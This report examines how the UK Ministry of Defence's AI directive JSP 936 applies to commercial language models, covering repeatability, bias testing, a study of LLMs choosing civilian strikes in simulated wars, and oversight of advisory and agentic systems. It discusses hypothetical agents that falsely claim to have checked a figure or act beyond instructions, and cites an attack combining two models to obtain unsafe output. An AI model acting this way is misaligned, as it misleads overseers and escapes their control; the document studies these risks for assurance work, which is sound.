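In June 2025 a parliamentary question asked the defence secretary for his assessment of how non-deterministic AI behaviour might affect the validity of training simulations and operational planning exercises. Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2025) reproduces the 25 June reply from Luke Pollard, a junior defence minister. Pollard said the ministry may use non-deterministic systems "such as Large Language Models" and that JSP 936 provides a "robust framework" for risks around human control and unpredictability. He said the ministry expected simulations and planning exercises to need robust assurance "so that outcomes remain valid and repeatable", but he did not describe any assessment.

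Whether this fits paragraph 73 depends on the meaning of "repeatable", a word the directive does not use. If it means that the assistant must produce the same plan every time, the minister was asking for more than paragraph 73 requires, because that paragraph accepts that outputs will not be entirely predictable. If it means only that results must stay within acceptable limits when staff repeat an exercise, the two agree. The second meaning is more likely, because Pollard spoke of outcomes and paragraph 73 also concerns "intended outcomes". It also makes more sense in practice, since trainees can benefit from a simulated enemy that behaves differently each time, so long as an instructor can compare two classes fairly. In real planning, identical answers could be a weakness, because an enemy with the same commercial model could ask it what British planners are likely to do.

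Validity is harder to establish than repeatability. A team can make a model more repeatable by changing its settings, but it must check separately whether the repeated answer is any good. The minister's answer does not amend the directive, so teams still have to follow paragraph 73 and choose their own criteria.

### How Dstl's guide builds confidence

Dstl last updated its guide to assurance, one of its short introductory "biscuit books", in December 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the guide, Dstl stresses that assurance is not a guarantee. Evidence for assurance comes partly from how developers built the system and partly from tests of the finished product. The team arranges this evidence in a logical argument called an assurance case.

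That case should include evidence against the system as well as for it. Testers should try to make the system misbehave, and if they find no negative evidence, Dstl suggests that they "probably haven't looked hard enough". Riskier or more widely used systems need more evidence. Most of the evidence about a commercial language model will have to come from testing the product, because suppliers publish little about how they build their models.

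Some of the guide's advice suits language models well. Because requirements for AI tend to be vague, Dstl recommends that teams consider focusing on safety and on what should not happen. "The assistant should never recommend a bridge that cannot carry the heaviest vehicle" is much easier to test than "the assistant should give good planning advice". The guide also describes simple monitoring software that can replace a failed output with a default. Such a monitor could block a recommendation to use a bridge that is too weak and refer the captain to the engineers. If the team can trust the monitor, it needs less confidence in the model, but the model must still give acceptable answers often enough to be useful.

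The guide does not mention language models. Its examples are mostly vehicles, medical robots and software that recognises pedestrians or road signs, and a team cannot directly substitute a chatbot for them. Dstl treats an algorithm as something that maps an input to an output, which implies that a tester who shows the software a picture and gets "stop sign" has learned what it does with that picture. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so one correct answer shows only that the model can answer correctly. The tester has to ask the same question repeatedly and record how often the answer passes.

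Choosing the test questions is also harder. Dstl distinguishes all the inputs that software can accept from those expected in use, and gives special attention to inputs that could come from a failed component or an attacker. A chatbot can accept any text, so testers cannot cover its inputs by spacing tests evenly. The guide's alternative is coverage that is meaningful in context, such as similar numbers of images from different environmental conditions. A team could do the same for planning questions by varying the terrain, the size of the force and the quality of the reports.

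In 2021 it was "as yet, an unanswered question" how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk, and Dstl concluded that teams had to argue each case separately. It does not appear to have published a newer assurance guide that covers language models. The contents of its biscuit book *AI, Data Science and Machine Learning*, which it expanded in 2025, include measures of success and the technology's imperfections, but no section on assurance. Its wargaming study tested a use of language models but did not set out a general method. The DAIC, a separate body, does describe an assurance process for AI in its 2026 handbook, according to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*.

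### Twenty runs of one planning question

Suppose a headquarters asks its assistant which of three surveyed crossings a column should use. It asks 20 times with the same reports, starting a new session each time so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. Seventeen answers recommend the north bridge and three recommend a ford. The agreement rate is 17 ÷ 20, or 85 per cent.

Twenty runs are a small sample of what the assistant would do over thousands. The Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a proportion from a small sample, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

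(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is 0.85, *n* is 20, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, which gives an interval from about 64 to 95 per cent. The assistant might recommend the north bridge in fewer than two runs out of three, or in nearly all of them. With 170 matching answers out of 200, the interval would narrow to between 79 and 89 per cent. Even if the true rate is 85 per cent, two headquarters that each ask once will both be told to use the north bridge only 72 per cent of the time (0.85²).

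The team has to decide beforehand what counts as the same answer. Comparing the texts word for word would be pointless, because nearly all would differ. Comparing only the recommended crossing gives 85 per cent agreement, but some of the 17 answers may put the bridge's limit at 60 tonnes and others at 70. If the commander will rely on the figure as well as the recommendation, the team should compare both, and the agreement rate may be much lower.

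None of these numbers shows that the north bridge is the right choice. If it can carry 40 tonnes and the column includes vehicles of 60, all 17 answers that chose it are wrong, and the three that chose the ford may be the only useful ones. Setting the temperature to zero, or saving the first answer and showing it to everyone who asks, would raise agreement to nearly 100 per cent, but the bridge still could not carry the heaviest vehicles. A majority vote would remove errors that appear in a few runs by chance, but it would keep an error that the model makes in most runs, for example because one of the reports is out of date.

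*Beyond accuracy* reports this kind of shared disagreement with a human reference. The model gave 908 questions the same topic under all eight versions of its instructions, but the human coders had chosen a different topic for 191 of them, about one in five. The coders were not necessarily right. One MP's question about a women's refuge in financial crisis could reasonably count as either crime or social welfare. But the agreement across the eight versions could not show which topic was right, because all of them used the same model. In its advice on backup systems, Dstl similarly says that engineers can compare several algorithms that do the same job, but should check for common weaknesses, such as shared training data. Twenty runs of one model share their training data, settings and reports.

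Disagreement among the answers is more useful to the team than agreement. The three answers for the ford are an easily obtained warning that the question is hard or the reports conflict, and a good reason to ask an engineer. Even if all 20 answers had been for the north bridge, the team would still have needed to know its load limit.

### What UK guidance asks about stability

The 19 UK documents in the *Beyond accuracy* review are civil and do not include JSP 936. Some give non-binding guidance on stability. A guide by six national audit offices, including the UK's, recommends running the same prompt several times. The government's testing framework recommends looking for inconsistent or unexplained outputs from similar prompts. Neither sets a common measure of agreement or explains what to do about each disagreement. The EU's AI Act requires testing to ensure that high-risk systems perform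 consistently, but the provision does not name a measure for repeated runs.

The testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, defines reliability as "stability of performance under varying conditions". One of its example measures of stability is how much a model's accuracy varies between portions of the test data. This measure would not reveal the problem in the Prime Minister's Questions experiment, where about a quarter of the answers changed but accuracy hardly moved. *Beyond accuracy* also reports the framework's illustrative pass mark, which requires reviewers to find more than 80 per cent of sampled outputs acceptable. A system would pass if they accepted 17 out of 20, although the true acceptance rate could be as low as 64 per cent.

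JSP 936 does not explicitly require repeated runs. A team could include them in its performance targets under paragraph 76, or use them to supply the measures of uncertainty that paragraph 167 recommends. They could also help staff meet paragraph 172, which requires testing of both existing and new behaviour whenever AI is updated. That duty is difficult to meet if the supplier changes a hosted model without telling its customers. A team that stored its 20 answers and asked the same question again every week might notice the change. If the number of answers favouring the north bridge fell from 17 to 6 while the reports stayed the same, something in the assistant would almost certainly have changed.

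## Bias in models that the ministry did not train

Random variation makes an assistant's answers differ from one run to the next, whereas bias skews them in the same direction every time. If an assistant that helps to select people for promotion undervalues women's reports, asking it about one woman 20 times may produce 20 matching answers. Finding the bias requires comparing how the assistant treats women with how it treats men.

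### What the ministry means by bias

In paragraph 66 of the directive, the MOD describes unintended bias as a common problem in AI that can lead to unfair outcomes and harm groups or individuals. It attributes this bias more to designers' subconscious biases and skewed data than to malice, and warns that even AI designed to avoid human prejudice can discriminate. This can happen even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a promotion board that reads an AI assistant's summaries may never learn about strengths that a summary left out.

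Paragraph 68 gives physical harm, psychological harm and discrimination based on protected characteristics (traits such as sex, race and religion that UK equality law covers) as examples of harm. In war, the harm can be lethal. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, gives the example of a targeting system whose designers assume that using prepaid phone cards is a sign of being an enemy. If many civilians also use them, the system may mark those civilians as threats.

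Paragraph 67 requires defence organisations to create an open culture in which members of diverse teams feel safe to discuss problems with an AI system, whatever their rank. Someone who has lived where everybody buys prepaid cards could notice such a mistake at once, but only if the team includes that person and listens to them.

Even when bias is deliberate, paragraph 71 requires staff to consider the ethical harms it causes and mitigate them as appropriate. The paragraph gives no example, but paragraph 157 comes close to one by suggesting that training data may need to over-represent things that are rare in the real world, so that the model classifies them properly. A team might add extra pictures of ambulances, for instance, and would then have to check how else the change had affected the system's judgements.

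The distinction between intended and unintended bias is less clear when the ministry buys a model, because the intentions are the supplier's. A supplier may deliberately train a chatbot to avoid discussing wounds in detail. An army medic would not want that bias, and the medic's team may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. The team does not need to know, since it has to deal with the harm either way.

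### What a buyer can and cannot check

Paragraph 69 requires staff to analyse "data, AI learning algorithms and models" for unwanted bias that may lead to unintentional harms. It makes no exception for models that somebody else trained. Paragraph 157 recommends that data be relevant to the intended use, complete, balanced and accurate. Paragraph 202 requires staff to assure and document where all training and testing data came from, including data from third parties, and whether it complies with the law and the ministry's ethical policy.

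A team that buys access to a commercial language model normally sees only the model's answers, so it can only partly meet the requirements in these paragraphs.

| Provision | Force | What a team with access alone can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open culture and diverse teams (67) | Must | Meet it in full |
| Analysis of data for bias (69) | Must | Analyse the documents it adds, but not the supplier's training data |
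| Analysis of learning algorithms (69) | Must | Read what the supplier discloses |
| Analysis of models (69) | Must | Test the outputs |
| Harms from intentional bias (71) | Must | Consider its own choices and any that the supplier discloses |
| Relevant, complete, balanced and accurate data (157) | Should | Apply this to its own documents and test questions |
| Data provenance (202) | Must | Document its own data, but not the supplier's |

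For the rest, the team would have to tailor the directive and manage the additional risk. Testing cannot fill the gap under paragraph 202, because no test of a model's answers can show whether the supplier had the right to use a particular text, and a test is unlikely to find a page that an adversary planted to change the answer to one rare question. Testing is much better suited to bias, because a biased model harms people through its output, which the team can see.

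The Ministry of Defence made a similar concession in its 2022 policy statement. It accepted that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully, and required only that staff be able to check a system or its outputs well enough to satisfy the people accountable for it. This passage comes under the principle of understanding, but the reasoning applies equally well to bias.

Documents help less, because a team can write a useful model card for a commercial model only if the supplier has disclosed enough about it. Model cards are short summaries of what a model is for and how well it works, and the ministry has an internal template for them. In a case study of its work with Dstl, the technology company Kainos describes teams that responded to the ministry's principles by drafting model cards and explanations of their data.

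The team's own documents deserve at least as much care, because the team can do everything paragraph 157 recommends with them. Suppose the promotion assistant looks up past reports as examples of good officers. If most of the officers in them are men from infantry regiments, the team has introduced its own skew, which it can correct without the supplier's help.

Delivery teams will probably have to do the testing, because the Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on Responsible AI Senior Officers states that these officers do not act as developers, testers or certifiers of AI systems. In a June 2026 open letter to staff, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, the ministry's leaders wrote that they want the most advanced commercial models available at every security classification as soon as possible. They also plan to explore, with the government's AI Security Institute,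 ways to rapidly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". These evaluations could help delivery teams, but the letter does not mention bias and commits the ministry only to exploring them. The ministry will need such tests much more often if it gets the models it wants.

### Finding bias in the outputs

A team could test a language model such as the promotion assistant for bias. Suppose the team takes 400 old appraisal reports and makes a male and a female version of each, changing only the officer's name and pronouns. It asks the assistant whether each officer should go before a promotion board, and the assistant recommends 212 of the men and 188 of the women.

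Even an unbiased assistant would answer some pairs differently, because its answers vary at random. But those differences should favour men and women about equally often. Suppose 44 reports succeed only in the man's version and 20 only in the woman's. With an unbiased assistant, a split at least this uneven among 64 such pairs would occur less than one time in a hundred.

The bias exists only as a pattern across many answers, so nobody could have found it from a single report. The assistant treated both versions alike in 336 of the 400 pairs, and any one of the differences in the other 64 might have been an accident.

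The method finds only bias linked to the details that testers think to vary. Swapping names and pronouns will not show how the assistant treats a career break, which may count against women more often than men. The phone cards in the ICRC's example are a similar stand-in for group membership, and a tester who varied only a person's stated nationality would miss their effect.

### Ninety simulated wars

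Testing a model for bias in military decisions is harder, because there are no old reports to edit. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, instead used simulated crises to examine how often language models chose to attack civilian targets, and whether their choices changed with the region where the war took place. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, because their makers had contracts with the US Department of Defense. All three are now old models, and none had been adapted for military use.

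In each simulation, one model played six invented nations for 14 turns. Every simulation began with a country called Oceana launching a surprise missile, air and amphibious attack on its neighbour Eastland, while Eastland's powerful friend Paxon hesitated. On every turn, each nation could send messages and choose up to three actions from a menu of 30. Half were actions such as patrols, diplomacy and sanctions. The other half were air strikes on five military targets, five civilian ones and five "dual-use" ones such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The menu made the consequences clear, describing the strike on a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm".

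Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each model, ten each set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. Only the name of the region changed. The nations had invented names so that the models would not imitate real countries.

Drinkall used two measures of legal risk. The civilian target rate is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. Any such strike conflicts with the principle of distinction, under which armed forces may attack only military objectives. The dual-use target rate counts strikes on targets that may be lawful but need careful judgement. Drinkall points out that the law binds people, not models, so the measures indicate what a commander would risk by approving a model's choices.

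Drinkall also measured the scale of the harm by giving each civilian and dual-use target a fixed score for expected civilian deaths. He adapted the idea from the casualty thresholds that American forces have used to decide who must approve a strike. Each score is the average number of deaths in the three deadliest matching incidents he found in a database of conflicts from 2015 to 2024. The scores range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

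| Result | LLaMA-3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 67% | About a third | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 1–4 | 6.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Chance of a civilian strike per turn, turns 10–14 | 47.3% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| Average harm score, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
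| Average harm score, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

All three models sometimes attacked civilians, and did so more often as the simulated war went on. The difference in the number of civilian strikes between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's figure was not clearly different from either. LLaMA-3.1's simulations were more likely than the other two models' to include at least one civilian strike. The models hardly differed in how often they hit dual-use targets. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model amounts to choosing a level of legal and moral risk.

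A short test could easily miss the problem. Six nations with three actions each over 14 turns make up to 252 choices per simulation, so LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. A tester who looked at a few dozen choices might have seen none. Gemini-2.5 attacked no civilian targets in the first four turns of any of its 30 simulations, so a tester who stopped there would have found no problem.

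The evidence of regional bias is much weaker. Drinkall found no significant difference between regions in strikes on civilians, but did find some in strikes on dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use targets in the Middle East than in the South China Sea, and 56 per cent more in Eastern Europe. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 per cent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed differences in the same direction, but they were too small to rule out chance. The models may treat infrastructure in some regions as less important, or they may merely associate the South China Sea with naval warfare, in which railways and bridges matter little. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

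The absence of differences between regions also does not prove that the models are even-handed. With ten simulations per region, a model could attack civilians in one simulation in one region and four in another, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 30 per cent of the time. Drinkall asks for more repetitions. He also suggests giving the nations real identities, which would be a better way to find bias about race, culture or religion, because his experiment varied the place but left the people anonymous.

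Drinkall acknowledges other limits. Half of the 30 options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and apart from the region he did not test how the wording of the instructions affected the results. The simulated world had no random events or uncertain information. The harm scores are useful for comparing models but not for predicting deaths, and the paper lists them inconsistently. One list of civilian targets includes an airport and another a school, and the refugee camp scores 86 in the first and 64 in the second. In the published instructions, Drinkall told each model to treat its decisions as having real consequences for human lives, but did not mention the laws of war. A military system would presumably include such rules and might behave much better, although Drinkall thinks some of the risks could plausibly remain after retraining.

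The study also does not compare models with people, so nobody can use its results to argue that a model is better or worse than the officers it would advise. It is therefore poor evidence of how a British headquarters' own system would behave, but much better evidence that models differ in their tendencies and that testers can measure the difference without seeing any training data.

### Whether paragraph 69 already requires a tendency to be measured

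The directive arguably already requires propensity testing, at least for bias. Staff must analyse a model for unwanted bias, which is a lean across many outputs and so cannot be established from a single one. A team without the training data or the algorithm has little to analyse except outputs, so it must collect many of them under comparable conditions and count the results, as in the promotion example. This is a propensity test, since the assistant in that example was able to treat both versions of a report alike and usually did.

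The argument that "analysis" requires measurement is strongest for models that the ministry did not train. A team that trained its own model could look for skew in the data, which would be a real analysis even without measurement. A team that bought its model could read the supplier's documents and record that it had found no cause for concern. But the supplier is unlikely to have tested the model on British Army appraisal reports, so the documents would contain little information about the bias that matters. Even for these models, paragraph 69 does not specify a method, a number of tests or an acceptable result, and a very small test might satisfy it.

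The more serious reply is that the JSP's account of bias may not cover everything Drinkall measures. Paragraphs 66 to 69 treat bias as a cause of harm to people, above all through unfair treatment. Drinkall's comparison of regions fits this description well, because people in one place might face more danger than people in another. His civilian target rate fits less well, because a model that attacked hospitals equally often everywhere would do terrible harm without being unfair to any group. Paragraph 69 would cover that model only if "bias" meant any systematic tendency.

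Deception and exceeding instructions are even further from bias. An assistant might fail to find a bridge's load limit but report that it has checked the figure, or an agent that should only draft an order might also send it. Neither is bias in any ordinary sense, but either could be a tendency and could be dangerous, though a particular case might harm nobody.

Some of the text supports a wider reading. The ethical principle in paragraph 49 covers unintended "biases or harms", the list of harms in paragraph 68 is open-ended, and the 2022 policy statement counts "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability" as a harm. An order sent too early could cause a military harm. But the principle requires those responsible to mitigate harms, while paragraph 69, which creates the duty to look for a pattern, mentions only bias. Paragraph 70 is a better basis for a wider duty because it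 calls for sufficient understanding of the AI's behaviour where harms may arise.

The argument is right that a team able to run the promotion test has most of what it needs to count how often the same assistant claims to have checked something it has not. But the reply seems right that paragraph 69 requires only the promotion test.

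## Human oversight of models that advise and models that act

People remain responsible for how the MOD uses a model, however well a team tests it. In the directive's cover note, the MOD bases its policy on "meaningful human control", exercised through "context-appropriate human involvement".

### What the ministry means by control

The directive does not define meaningful human control. "Context-appropriate" means that the kind and amount of human involvement depend on the use. Paragraph 58 requires staff to write down, for every agreed context of use, where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible and accountable. If the context changes, staff must review how people exert control and check that the lines of responsibility are still clear.

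A unit cannot alter a commercial language model, but the cover note allows control to come from the wider system, which could include a rule about who signs a document. The commitment to human involvement is most explicit for weapons that identify, select and attack targets, where the ministry's 2022 policy statement requires it. Under paragraph 56, the operator is not the only person responsible for how a system behaves, and the governance chain must identify responsible people at every level. An analyst who passes on a model's false answer should therefore not take all the blame.

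A person can also be present without controlling anything. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, discuss this risk under the name "nominal human control". The authors are Dstl researchers, though their paper does not represent ministry policy. Control is nominal when somebody is there mainly to satisfy a rule and lacks the time, understanding or power to change the result. The paper sets out six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work, each a matter of degree:

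- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- power to change the system's behaviour
- time to decide and step in
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- ability to predict what the system will do

The directive does not use this list, but a team could check its paragraph 58 statement against it.

### One intelligence summary

In a hypothetical example, a brigade headquarters receives 60 intelligence reports overnight. A language model drafts a one-page summary, an analyst has half an hour to check it, the intelligence officer signs it, and the commander reads it at 06:00. A report at 22:00 placed enemy tanks in a village, but another at 04:00 corrected the sighting, identifying the vehicles as farm machinery. The draft mentions the tanks but leaves out the correction.

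The paragraph 58 statement for this task might specify that the analyst checks the draft summary, the intelligence officer is accountable for it, and staff use it only to plan the day's patrols. If the artillery staff began using the summary to choose targets, the context would have changed, and the headquarters would have to re-examine the arrangement.

Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of how staff divide functions between people and AI. One purpose is to ensure that there is no "accountability gap", by which the ministry means that people remain both accountable for the system's effects and in control of them. The officer's signature settles who is accountable, but the assistant has in effect decided which of the 60 reports matter, and nobody can tell from a page of fluent text what it left out. At three minutes a report, the analyst would need three hours to read them all. In half an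 hour she can read ten, which gives her a one-in-six chance of reading the withdrawal if she picks them at random.

A better division of work would leave less to the model. If each report that corrects an earlier one includes the earlier report's reference number, ordinary software can pull out the corrections, and the analyst can read those first.

Users need to know what to look for. Paragraph 129 describes training as critical in helping them "calibrate their trust", which means relying on a system only as much as its performance in the current conditions justifies. It calls for training on edge cases that strain the team and make it fall back on other ways of working. Paragraph 130 recommends considering the same needs when planning training. Neither paragraph contains a "must", although paragraph 185 does require appropriate training and supervision until staff are competent.

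The analysts could practise checking summaries of old reports whose errors the trainers already know. They might learn that the assistant rarely gets a map reference wrong but often turns "possible tanks" into "tanks", and so spend their half-hour checking the caveats. They should also write some summaries without the assistant, so that they can still do it when the assistant fails.

*What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card produced with Dstl, describes a harder requirement. It draws on the scholars Heather Roff and David Danks, who distinguish trusting a tool because it is predictable from trusting a system because one understands its values, beliefs and dispositions. They argue that adaptive systems in war need the second kind of trust. For the summary assistant, that would mean measuring what it tends to do when reports conflict, then teaching this to analysts.

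Once the assistant is in service, paragraph 180 requires staff to monitor its performance "at an appropriate rate". Suppose it omits a withdrawal from one summary in 20, and a second analyst compares one summary a week with all its sources. She will take 20 weeks on average to find the first omission. By then the headquarters will have issued 140 summaries, about seven of them faulty. Checking every summary would find the first omission in about 20 days, but would take three hours a day.

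Paragraph 180 also recommends that a relevant expert make additional checks where AI supports important or risky decisions. If the commander proposed to send a company to meet the tanks, an intelligence specialist could go back to the original reports and find the withdrawal. But this check depends on somebody noticing that the decision is important. If the assistant had instead left out a genuine sighting, the commander would not have known there was a decision to make, and nobody would have called the specialist.

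### How well people catch errors

These arrangements work only if people who check outputs usually find the faults. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people who completed Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. Depending on the task, the agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the automatic checks missed, or code that visibly failed the checks. The researchers recorded participants' gaze, pulse and computer use, and asked them about their experience.

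Participants easily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only general checks or produced no evidence that could have exposed the fault. Others had such evidence and misread it.

The team had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, whose accounts suggest how people stop checking. One checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. These are recollections from a small group, and intelligence analysts may do better than programmers because they are trained to question sources. But the missing withdrawal is also a silent defect, because nothing in a smooth summary would prompt the analyst to look for it.

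Showing people more of an agent's work does not necessarily help them check it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people verify what an agent has done. With an existing display of the agent's steps and summaries of them, participants missed small errors that had a large impact. The researchers later built a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Paragraph 123 recommends interfaces that help users understand a system's behaviour. A headquarters that tested such an interface only by asking analysts how confident they felt could easily conclude that it had improved their accuracy when it had not.

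The evidence for building human decisions into the work itself is more encouraging. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) compared an AI-assisted workflow for social science, which could stop a study at a human checkpoint, with an unconstrained version. The unconstrained version could carry weak designs and infeasible analyses through to results that looked ready to publish. The workflow with checkpoints sharply reduced critical failures, and helped most with a historical dataset that the public literature seldom covers. In a substantial share of its runs, the study's design still could not support its conclusions. The gain came from the workflow as a whole, so the human decisions may not explain all of it. Still, the result suggests placing checks where the model's training data is least likely to cover the material, such as reports about a newly formed enemy unit.

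Checking also takes time, and accuracy scores may not show how much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a comparison of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a target of 76 per cent reliability, one needed 39.2 per cent human review and the other 29.6 per cent. A headquarters that compared only their accuracy would not know that one required almost a third more checking.

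### The "open loop" premise

In paragraph 37, the ministry describes digital systems as often more "open loop" than robots. Footnote 8 defines a system as open loop if its output does not go directly back into the system that supplies its input. This definition concerns feedback, not whether a person stands between the output and its effect, though the ministry's example of a false answer that misleads an operator may suggest otherwise. Paragraph 29 accepts that a digital system may send its output to another system. Feedback and human checking can therefore occur in any combination.

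| | No direct feedback | Direct feedback |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks first | The analyst reads the summary before it goes to the commander | The analyst approves each database search, and the model uses the results to choose the next one |
| Nobody checks first | The assistant posts its summary straight to other headquarters | The model searches, reads the results and searches again |

An assistant that posts summaries straight to other headquarters is open loop under footnote 8, yet a false summary could reach all of them before anyone had checked it. Feedback can also happen slowly. If the headquarters files each signed summary in the database that the assistant searches the next night, a false report of tanks becomes a source for the assistant, now with an officer's approval. This may not count as "direct" feedback, but it still returns the error to the assistant.

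The assumption that a person reads the output first works well enough for simple uses. *Human in the loop (HITL)*, published by the UK's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), describes many early defence applications as low-risk office work, where it is easier to keep a person involved.

The term "open loop" suits agents much less well, because they act through tools such as search programs and messaging systems. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or reaches a limit. When the model queries a database, its output goes directly to the system that supplies its next input, so the agent is not open loop even by the ministry's definition.

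Suppose the headquarters lets its assistant search the intelligence database, request drone flights and update a shared map. At 22:05, the agent reads the report of tanks, marks them on the map and diverts a drone to the village from the river crossing it was watching. The report is withdrawn at 04:00, and this time the agent includes the withdrawal, so the summary that the analyst checks at 05:30 is correct. But the analyst controlled only the wording of the summary, not the agent's earlier actions. By then, nobody has watched the crossing for hours, and a supply convoy has taken a longer route to avoid the village.

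The agent's request here was reasonable given the information it had. Agents also sometimes take actions that nobody requested. Testers can count these actions, but a check of the final text might not reveal them either.

### Whether an agent is an autonomous system

In paragraph 32, the ministry describes an autonomous system as one that can act on high-level goals from human operators. It perceives its environment, acts to bring about a desired state, and can choose among courses of action "without depending on human oversight and control", although people may still oversee it. The ministry contrasts this with an automated system, which performs only pre-programmed actions.

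The intelligence agent appears to fit the description. Its operators give it a goal, such as keeping the picture of enemy forces up to date, and it chooses the searches and drone requests itself. Only the term "operating environment" has to be read broadly, to cover a database and a map. The agent would still fit if every request required approval, because the description depends on what a system is capable of doing without oversight.

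The agent is best read as both a digital system and an autonomous one, although the description appears under the heading "Robotic and Autonomous Systems", a class that paragraph 29 describes as physical platforms that typically move. Paragraph 34 says that autonomous systems need not be robotic, and paragraph 29 says that the line between the two classes is blurred.

The classification brings specific requirements. Under paragraph 35, staff must consider how higher levels of autonomy reduce the scope for human decisions. A footnote adds that human involvement must provide meaningful control over the operation and effects of an autonomous system. For the intelligence agent, the effects would include the diverted drone as well as the summary. Paragraph 36 requires staff who buy a civilian system of this class to identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for and test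 for any drop in performance. A headquarters that classed its agent only as a digital system might overlook these requirements.

Under either label, paragraph 54 requires an analysis of how the system affects people in every mode and at every level of autonomy, and paragraph 125 requires the same for the division of functions. If the headquarters wants the agent to run without approvals when the night shift is short-staffed, it has to analyse that mode too.

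### Eight assumptions behind the tests

The agent's risk owner will also need test evidence, which may support less confidence than it appears to. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026 by researchers in a programme at Arcadia Impact, examines how far current methods can justify confidence in agents. The researchers reviewed 26 documents, mainly from US, UK and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source made clear what was tested, at which stage of the system's life and against what criterion. They also interviewed about a dozen people who work on military testing, procurement, AI evaluation or policy.

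They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the methods rely on, and they conclude that agents weaken all eight. The examples below apply each assumption to the intelligence agent.

| Assumption behind ordinary tests | How the intelligence agent could weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can define and group the possible behaviours | It can combine searches, drone requests and map changes in countless ways |
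| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which reports to read as it works |
| The connected systems stay the same | Staff link it to an ally's database after the tests |
| Repeated trials sample one stable process | A small difference in the first search changes every later step |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | Its stored notes from earlier nights alter its behaviour, though the software is the same |
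| The objective stays fixed | It drifts from covering the whole area to pursuing one doubtful sighting |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | A second agent treats its doubtful sighting as a fact |
| A person can supervise the system effectively | It makes requests faster than the analyst can read them |

The researchers inferred these weaknesses from the properties of agents and from descriptions of the methods. They did not test any agents or measure how often tests mislead. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed better practice in classified programmes.

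They cite experimental evidence for some of the assumptions. In one experiment, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. The attacker combined the models on purpose, which is not how a headquarters would use them, but the result shows that testing each part separately can miss a danger in the combination.

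The researchers name effective supervision as an assumption but do not assess how to test it. Testing it would require studies of people, which their collection of testing practices does not include. It would also require a stable measure of the agent's performance, because nobody can judge whether an analyst trusts an agent too much without knowing how well it works. The same difficulty affects the training in paragraphs 129 and 130. If the agent's stored notes change its behaviour from month to month, analysts who learned its weaknesses in March may be looking for the wrong ones in June.

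One of the paper's scenarios shows how supervision can fail even with a person present throughout. A system continually proposes new tasks for military units, and an officer approves or rejects them. The more proposals the system makes, the more work the officer has, and the officer has the least time when the fighting is heaviest. The approval rate may rise because the proposals have improved or because approving them has become a habit. An officer who approves 98 proposals out of 100 may have stopped the only two bad ones, or may have rejected two good ones and let two bad ones through. The researchers recommend measuring rejections and recording the reasons. A headquarters could also include known bad proposals in an exercise and count how many the officer stops.

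The time each approval takes limits how many requests a person can handle. At 15 seconds each, 40 requests an hour take ten minutes of the analyst's time, but 400 would take 100 minutes. Organisations seem to have kept most deployed agents within such limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields, in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

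People who cannot supervise every step can set limits beforehand. Boardman and McNeish point out that communications may fail, or that a system may have to respond too quickly for a person to intervene. Control then has to come from earlier decisions about where, when and how the system may operate and what should make it stop. The agentic testing paper finds that testers who cannot support a broad claim that an agent is reliable may still be able to support narrower claims, for example that software blocks forbidden actions before they happen.

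To limit its agent as paragraph 75 requires, the headquarters could give it read-only access to the database, cap the number of searches, and require the analyst's approval for drone flights and map updates. The analyst might then have five requests a night, and time to ask what the drone would stop watching if it went to the village. These limits would not reveal that the original summary left out the withdrawal, because software that blocks forbidden actions does not detect omissions.

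## How the directive is applied through guidance, suppliers and reporting

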